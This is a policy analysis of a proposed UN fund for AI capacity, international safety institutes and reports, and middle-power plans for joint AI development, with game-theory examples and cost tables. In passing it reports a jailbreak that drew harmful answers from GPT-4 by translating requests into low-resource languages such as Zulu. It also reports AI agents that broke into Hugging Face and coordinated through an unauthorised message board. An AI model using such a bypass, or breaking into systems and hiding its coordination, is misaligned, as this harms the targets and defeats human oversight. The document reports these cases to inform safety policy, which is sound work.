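### What happens when each donor decides alone

The fund is a summation good for its donors, because every dollar adds to the same total. Suppose ten rich governments benefit equally from it. The fund pays for the best projects first, so each further dollar is worth less. When the fund holds *F* billion dollars, another dollar is worth 1.5 − 0.5*F* dollars to each government. A government that decides alone stops giving once the fund reaches $1 billion, because another dollar is then worth only a dollar to it. The ten together would gain from every dollar up to $2.8 billion.

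A foundation then offers to help. The result depends on how it gives its money.

| Arrangement | Governments give ($ billion) | Foundation gives ($ billion) | Size of fund ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments decide alone | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Foundation first gives $1 billion | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Foundation matches every government dollar | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Each government pays a tenth of every dollar | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |

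If the foundation gives $1 billion unconditionally, its gift replaces government money. If it instead matches government contributions, adding a dollar to the fund costs a government only 50 cents, and the same $1 billion doubles the fund. Fixed shares work best because each government pays only 10 cents for every dollar added, but governments would have to agree to them, as they did for the ozone fund.

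Real donors would probably not cut back so completely, since some give out of conviction or to get credit. In the laboratory games, groups whose members paid early were more likely to succeed. But those groups had to reach a target to get anything, whereas $1 billion for AI capacity is useful even if the other $2 billion is never raised. Guterres's successor would therefore do better to ask foundations and companies to match government contributions than to ask them to give first.

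Voluntary funds can still raise large sums. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, with the United States as its largest donor. Donors could see people dying of these diseases and count those the fund treated. Supporters of an AI fund would find it harder to show what a trained official or a national strategy had prevented.

The UN plan includes ways to make the funding more reliable. Large technology platforms could donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion a year that way would take $6 trillion to $30 trillion of transactions, so most of the big platforms would have to join, and any of them could stop donating. Bonds look more dependable. For vaccines, governments signed legally binding pledges lasting 10–20 years, and the World Bank raised money from investors against those pledges. This nearly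 doubled the funding of the vaccine buyer Gavi in the scheme's first five years. The pledges also prevented a government from dropping out the following year and leaving others to pay.

### Better crisis response or just more AI

Supporters can argue that the fund would protect donors as well as recipients by strengthening the weakest links in shared networks. According to the UN plan, basic AI capacity would help officials write better laws, universities train specialists and governments take part in setting international standards.

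Language is a less obvious weak link. AI models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to a November brief from the UN Panel. In 2023, researchers at Brown University got harmful answers from GPT-4 by translating their requests into languages such as Zulu. Attackers anywhere can do the same, so a country that tests models in its own language can help developers close a gap that endangers people elsewhere.

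The objection is that the fund would mostly spread the use of AI. Guterres called the $3 billion a small price for "AI diffusion". The first benefits listed in the UN plan are trying out AI in public services and encouraging new businesses. The plan's measures of success are changes in AI capability and use, and their effects on development. These measures would not show whether a country could contain an attack.

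Wider use of AI can also increase the total number of failures, even if each service becomes safer. Suppose a country has 100 public services that depend on AI, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year, so it can expect one failure a year. If the fund pays for 200 more services and halves the risk for all 300, the country can expect 1.5. Its citizens may still be better off because of the extra services, but neighbours that share its networks would face more failures.

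Supporters could reply that poorer countries will adopt AI with or without the fund, so the fund would mainly affect how safely they do it. That seems right for cheap commercial chatbots, but it is less convincing for the services the fund is meant to make possible, which these countries could not otherwise afford.

The plan is currently a development programme that would improve crisis response as a by-product. Donors could change this cheaply. The plan already suggests paying some grants only when a country reaches agreed milestones. One milestone could be restoring a hospital's records from a backup within a day. The Prime Minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, asked in Bridgetown for another useful ability, a "kill switch" that would let a government cut off a model in an emergency. The switch might cost little, but the government would need staff who knew when to use it.

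Recipients may have priorities other than safety. Tanner and colleagues report that, before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A health minister might reasonably prefer a diagnostic tool to an emergency drill. If richer countries want the drill for their own protection, they should pay for it in addition to the tool.

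### Reports that anyone can use

Safety research is easier to share than equipment, and governments, companies and universities already produce several kinds of shared knowledge.

| Source of knowledge | Who pays | Who does the work | Who can use the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | The UN's existing budget and voluntary donors | 40 experts | Anyone |
| International AI Safety Report | Mainly the British government | About 100 experts | Anyone |
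| Singapore Consensus | Singapore as organiser, and probably the contributors' employers | More than 100 contributors | Anyone |
| Network of government institutes | Each government pays for its own institute | The institutes' staff | Anyone for published tests, otherwise members |

Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report after hosting an AI summit in 2023, and its AI Security Institute provides the staff who coordinate the work. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN Panel. The UN Panel's review of much the same evidence adds little to the science, but it may still be worth having because governments that distrust a British project may accept findings from a panel drawn from every region.

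The 2026 Singapore Consensus sets out which research should come next. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) prepared it after a meeting that Singapore organised in May. The contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. The new edition gives society's ability to withstand AI failures the same prominence as safe development, because growing harm had shown that prevention was not enough.

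These projects probably exist because they are cheap. A government that wants a good review of the evidence can pay for one by itself, like country A in the ten-country example, and everyone else can read it. Singapore and Britain also gain influence and prestige by organising the work.

Companies that read a report are not obliged to act on it. Bengio and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Reports also arrive too late to help with an emergency. In September the UN Panel published a brief on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face in July. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the brief explained how the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. That explanation could help other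 developers prevent a repeat, but it came two months after Hugging Face needed help.

### What the government institutes share

AI safety institutes can work faster because they test models themselves. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) describes how the United States promoted an international network of these institutes. The network began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator.

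The members run joint tests, but their resources are very unequal. Britain started its institute with £100 million, while the American one started with $10 million. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has access that money cannot easily buy, through agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release.

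One institute's careful test of a model could warn every country, so testing is partly a best-shot good. The best-placed institute has good reason to run such tests anyway, since its own government wants to know what the model can do. Getting it to share the results is harder. A full account of a dangerous ability might help attackers or reveal a company's secrets, so some findings will stay within the network or a single government. Countries outside the network must then rely on what members choose to publish.

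### The 2023 proposal for an international safety project

Before most of these bodies existed, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four kinds of international institution that governments might create. Its most ambitious research proposal was an AI Safety Project, which would bring leading researchers together and give them large amounts of computing power and access to advanced models. The paper compared the project to CERN, the European physics laboratory, and ITER, an international project to build a fusion reactor.

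| Proposed in 2023 | Closest equivalent at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| A commission to build expert agreement on risks | UN Panel and International AI Safety Report |
| An organisation to set standards and perhaps check compliance | None worldwide, though Guterres wants governments to agree on a common framework within a year |
| A partnership to widen access to advanced AI | The proposed UN fund |
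| An AI Safety Project | National institutes and some jointly funded grants |

The closest existing equivalent to the safety project is the Alignment Project, which Britain's institute launched in July 2025 with £15 million for outside researchers. Its partners included Canada's institute, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. It gives grants to researchers around the world rather than running a shared laboratory.

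Ho and colleagues warned that the project might not get access to the best models and might take safety researchers away from the companies building them. Developers have since given some national institutes access, which suggests that they will cooperate with a government they know. They would probably be more reluctant to give it to a laboratory with Chinese and American staff, especially because some safety research also makes AI more capable.

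The loss of company researchers to the project would matter less if it published their findings, because everyone could then use safety methods that a company might have kept to itself. But researchers who left a company for an international laboratory could no longer change a model before its release and could only recommend changes.

An international laboratory could avoid the UN fund's free-rider problem if it were funded like CERN, whose members must pay shares based on national income and so cannot wait for others to contribute. But unlike CERN, an AI laboratory would be working on technology that companies are racing to sell.

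### American and Chinese alternatives to a UN fund

The United States has opposed a larger UN role in AI. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against, the Associated Press reported. In September Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A US contribution to the fund therefore looks unlikely for now.

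The United States will pay for AI projects abroad that serve its own interests. It leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI equipment. In July it offered grants of $1 million to $50 million for a system to speed up and verify shipments, starting with Panama's ports. Unlike a contribution to a UN fund, these payments bring benefits that the United States can keep, such as safer supply chains and closer partners.

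China speaks more warmly of the UN. According to Global Issues, it was among more than 20 countries that nominated centres for a UN network on AI training and cooperation. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh call for a global system centred on the UN in their study, which was published by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. But China is also building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, and its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. China has not announced a contribution to the UN's fund, which would cost more than supporting the UN as a forum.

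Rival programmes could take money from a common fund. According to the UN plan, separate funds may duplicate work and still miss some countries. For example, African leaders agreed in 2025 to set up a $60 billion AI fund, but even if it covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing. Several such funds were also announced without identifying where the money would come from.

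Rivalry might still increase total aid. A government competing for influence cannot free-ride on its rival's aid, because the rival would get the credit. If Washington and Beijing each tried to win over the same countries, those countries could receive more than either government would have given to the UN. The money would go mainly to places with ports, minerals or useful votes, and a poor country with none of these could remain a weak link.

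Governments may be able to cooperate in an emergency before a common fund exists, since even those that will not pay into one may have reason to warn each other. The Center on International Cooperation reports, for example, that the United States and China have made a narrow deal on AI incidents.

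## Joint AI development by middle powers

The UN fund would help poorer countries use AI that others control. Middle powers, meaning countries other than the United States and China that have substantial wealth or influence, are considering building advanced AI together so that no foreign government could take it away. This would cost much more than the fund.

### Losing access to foreign AI

The US order of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, made these plans more urgent. Two weeks later the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the restrictions. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

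*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) warns that a country that supplies AI could harm those that depend on it without cutting off their access, by copying sensitive data, keeping its best models for itself or demanding worse terms of trade. A country that avoids these risks by using less foreign AI may fall behind economically and militarily. The paper estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%.

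War can also interrupt access. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) describes attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 that disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries not involved in the fighting.

### The Oxford blueprint

Abecassis and colleagues published their plan through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in November 2025, seven months before the shutdown. It is for "AI bridge powers", countries that have AI researchers, data and computing power but cannot keep up with the leaders on their own. The plan does not list these countries, though most of the computing centres it describes are in the EU.

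Pooling makes sense because training a model costs the same whether one country uses it or twenty, though the cost of running it grows with the number of users. In the blueprint's projections, a leading training run costs $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and a leading computing cluster costs $20.6 billion. Development involves several runs and many failed experiments, so the full cost would be higher.

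Members could contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and receive licences and access in proportion. The model is CERN, but fair shares would be harder to calculate in an AI partnership, because someone would have to put a monetary value on datasets and research teams, and each member would have reason to overstate the value of its own contributions.

Governments would supervise the partnership but leave daily decisions to its managers. There would be fewer main research sites than members, so some governments would pay without getting a laboratory. The founders would choose whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. Other countries could take part at a lower level as research partners.

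Abecassis and colleagues are optimistic about recruitment because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. However, that count includes people who grew up outside those two countries but now work for American companies, and the partnership would have to persuade them to leave those jobs.

The blueprint has no rule for countries that join late, and it needs one. Suppose the project has an even chance of success and each founder pays $10 billion. A country that joins only after the project has succeeded avoids the risk of paying for a failure, so waiting is cheaper on average unless latecomers have to pay at least $20 billion. If every country waits for this reason, nobody builds the model.

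### The Moonshot

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written days after the June shutdown, estimates that it would cost middle powers about $500 billion over four years to build a model as good as the best American ones.

| Item | Estimated cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Subsidies and payments to keep voters' support | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
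| Renting computers at the start | 25 |
| Energy and power grids | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents | 3 |

Leicht admits the computing figures could be far off. More than half of the total would pay for about 3 million advanced chips and the buildings to house them. Governments would have to provide most of the money, because private investors would see little prospect of profit.

The EU, Canada and Australia would probably start the project, with an open invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea. For the first three, $125 billion a year is roughly half a per cent of their combined national income. Countries that joined later would pay more. Other countries could buy guaranteed access one level below the members', without full voting rights.

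The project would look like a private company, with a small group of highly paid founders and staff from American developers and from firms such as France's Mistral. Member governments would own it. Each would appoint a senior "project czar" to explain the government's needs to the company and vice versa.

Leicht expects American pressure throughout the project. The United States could block sales of chips, withhold the AI agents that write code, or threaten members over trade and defence. The coalition could respond by withholding the Dutch chipmaking machines, raw materials and perhaps memory chips that the American AI industry needs. Leicht calls this threat a "coercion shield" and hopes it would lead Nvidia, which sells most of the advanced chips, to lobby Washington on the project's behalf.

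Abecassis and colleagues think that even a project that never caught up would leave its members with trained people, better data and useful infrastructure. Leicht thinks it would be a waste, because a second-best model would be little help if the United States withholds its best models, and buying American models is cheaper if it does not.

Leicht overlooks short interruptions like the 18-day one in June. A bank could probably defend itself for 18 days with a model several months behind the best. A modest backup therefore has some value in a crisis, even if it could never compete commercially.

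Leicht lets readers take the essay as a plan or as an attempt to discredit joint development by working out what it would require. The ending favours the second reading, because Leicht does not expect treasuries to risk $500 billion on a speculative technical bet and thinks middle powers will have to rely on access deals with the United States for now.

### Why a club limits free-riding

Access to a jointly built model would be a club good, meaning members could refuse it to countries that did not pay. Suppose the model costs $100 billion and each of ten countries values it at $15 billion. If the members publish it, a country that drops out saves its $10 billion share and still gets the model. If only members can use it, a country that drops out saves $10 billion but loses a model it values at $15 billion, so each country prefers to pay.

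This works only for benefits the club can withhold. If its researchers published a better way to make AI safe, or its diplomats won stricter rules for American developers, non-members would benefit too.

### Nordhaus's climate club

A club can also penalise outsiders, which helps when it cannot withhold the main benefit. The economist William Nordhaus proposed this for climate change in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members.

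Nordhaus tested the idea in a model that divided the world into 15 regions. Without a tariff, the only stable coalitions cut emissions very little. With a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. At $100 a ton, even a 10% tariff did not bring them all in.

In the earlier treaty model with ten identical countries, restraint costs a country 10 and brings it a benefit of 4, so it saves 6 by staying out. If each member's tariff costs an outsider 1, an outsider facing seven members loses 7 and would rather join. If the only members were the three countries that form a stable treaty without tariffs, their tariffs would cost the outsider only 3, and it would stay out. Such a club therefore needs many members before it can grow by itself.

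Middle powers could not easily use such tariffs against the leading AI countries. Nordhaus assumed that penalised countries would not retaliate, but the United States could respond with its own tariffs or stop selling chips. The penalty would also be too small to dissuade a government that expected AI to bring lasting military superiority. If a leading country sold the club $500 billion of goods a year, a 3% tariff would cost its exporters around $15 billion.

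A climate tariff also has a simple purpose, since an outsider can escape it by adopting the carbon price. An AI tariff would have to make the United States share its models or accept safety limits, and the two sides could keep arguing about whether the country had done enough. Leicht's threat to withhold supplies has a better chance because its only demand is that American companies keep selling chips. Carrying out the threat would still be expensive for the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the chipmaking machines.

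### Separate deals with Washington

The United States could break up a club by making better offers to individual members. In the $100 billion example, each departure raises the cost for those that remain.

| Members | Each pays ($ billion) | Each gains ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 14.3 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 16.7 | −1.7 |

The United States has to offer the first member slightly more than $5 billion to leave the group. The second needs only $3.9 billion, and the group collapses after four departures. The four offers total about $12 billion, while the joint model would have been worth $150 billion to the ten countries.

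Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, partly because they depend on American security guarantees. Even Canada, which has moved closer to other middle powers, has kept its American options open. Prime Minister Mark Carney pointed out that Anthropic had given the Canadian government access to Mythos, according to The Star's *Wary of Americans, Canada bets on its own AI* (2026).

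Leicht would remedy this by making members commit most of their money, staff and computers at the start, with no right to take them back. If each of the ten countries had already paid $6 billion, leaving would save it only $4 billion, and Washington would have to offer more than $11 billion instead of $5 billion. Abecassis and colleagues can also reply that access through a partnership is more secure than a bilateral deal, which a later American government could cancel.

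### Another competitor in the race

A joint project could also make a slowdown harder to arrange, because any agreement would need the consent of a third developer. Stauffacher argues that countries can own their computers and still cooperate, but that wanting to train frontier models gives them less reason to accept safety limits. If each developer that races adds an independent 4% chance of disaster, going from two developers to three raises the total risk from 7.8% to 11.5%.

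Abecassis and colleagues reply that a public partnership would not have to pursue short-term profits and could concentrate on making AI reliable. They also hope researchers would prefer a responsible employer, forcing other developers to improve their practices to keep staff. Both effects are plausible, but they reduce commercial pressure rather than rivalry between governments. Leicht's project would exist to match the United States, and it would hire people from American developers partly to learn their methods.

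European leaders already describe their plans as a race. In December, President Emmanuel Macron said he was convinced that Europeans could win it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. The founding agreement could include a stronger safeguard by committing the partnership to join any verified slowdown that American and Chinese developers accept. Middle powers could then offer some restraint of their own in negotiations, which they can't do today.

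### Countries that cannot afford to join

Excluding free-riders also excludes countries that are too poor to pay. In the example, a country that could afford only $1 billion would not get the model, even though letting it in would cost the members little beyond the computing it used. Fees based on income, like those of the ozone fund, would solve part of this problem, but the poorest countries could pay almost nothing.

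Stauffacher expects most countries to reject binding rules on extreme AI risks unless they get access to the technology. These countries could adapt open models to their own languages and needs, share regional computing centres, and ask development banks to pay for open models that anyone can use. Two Swiss universities have already published such a model, Apertus, along with its training data and methods.

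Abecassis and colleagues do not rule out publishing the partnership's models, and they think members with different interests would struggle to agree to withhold a model from everyone else. But publishing the best model would bring back free-riding, and criminals could remove its safeguards.

The club could instead publish older, less dangerous models and use its best model on behalf of poorer countries, for example to check the software in their hospitals. Members would keep most of the advantage they paid for, and attackers would have fewer weak networks through which to reach members.

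### What governments did in 2026

Governments have begun to cooperate, but on a much smaller scale than either plan requires. In February, Canada and Germany launched an alliance on computing power, research and skills, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Digital Watch's *Canada and Finland set out sovereign technology and AI cooperation agenda* reports that Finland may take part. In March, Canada and Norway agreed to explore joint work on frontier models with safety as a basic design principle, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026).

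Canada and Germany also backed the Canadian company Cohere's purchase of Germany's Aleph Alpha. Outlook India's *Canada warns foreign AI dependence threatens data security and competitiveness* values the combined company at around $20 billion. In October, Canada and the EU promised in the European Council's *Joint Statement* (2026) to work together on cloud services, computing power, data and models.

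Middle powers want to depend less on AI companies but have far less to spend on AI than those companies do. Canada has committed C$2 billion to computing power, while Meta plans to invest C$13 billion in a single data centre in Alberta, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*.

The European Future AI Initiative, which seven EU countries launched with the European Commission on 2 December, is the closest project yet to the Oxford blueprint. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) lists the seven as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. They will combine public computing power with private investment in a joint laboratory. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years to the non-profit project, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026).

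Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. That is well under 1% of Leicht's budget and less than half of the $2.8 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for a single leading training run in 2027. The laboratory may produce good research, but with this budget it could not replace American models if its members lost access to them.
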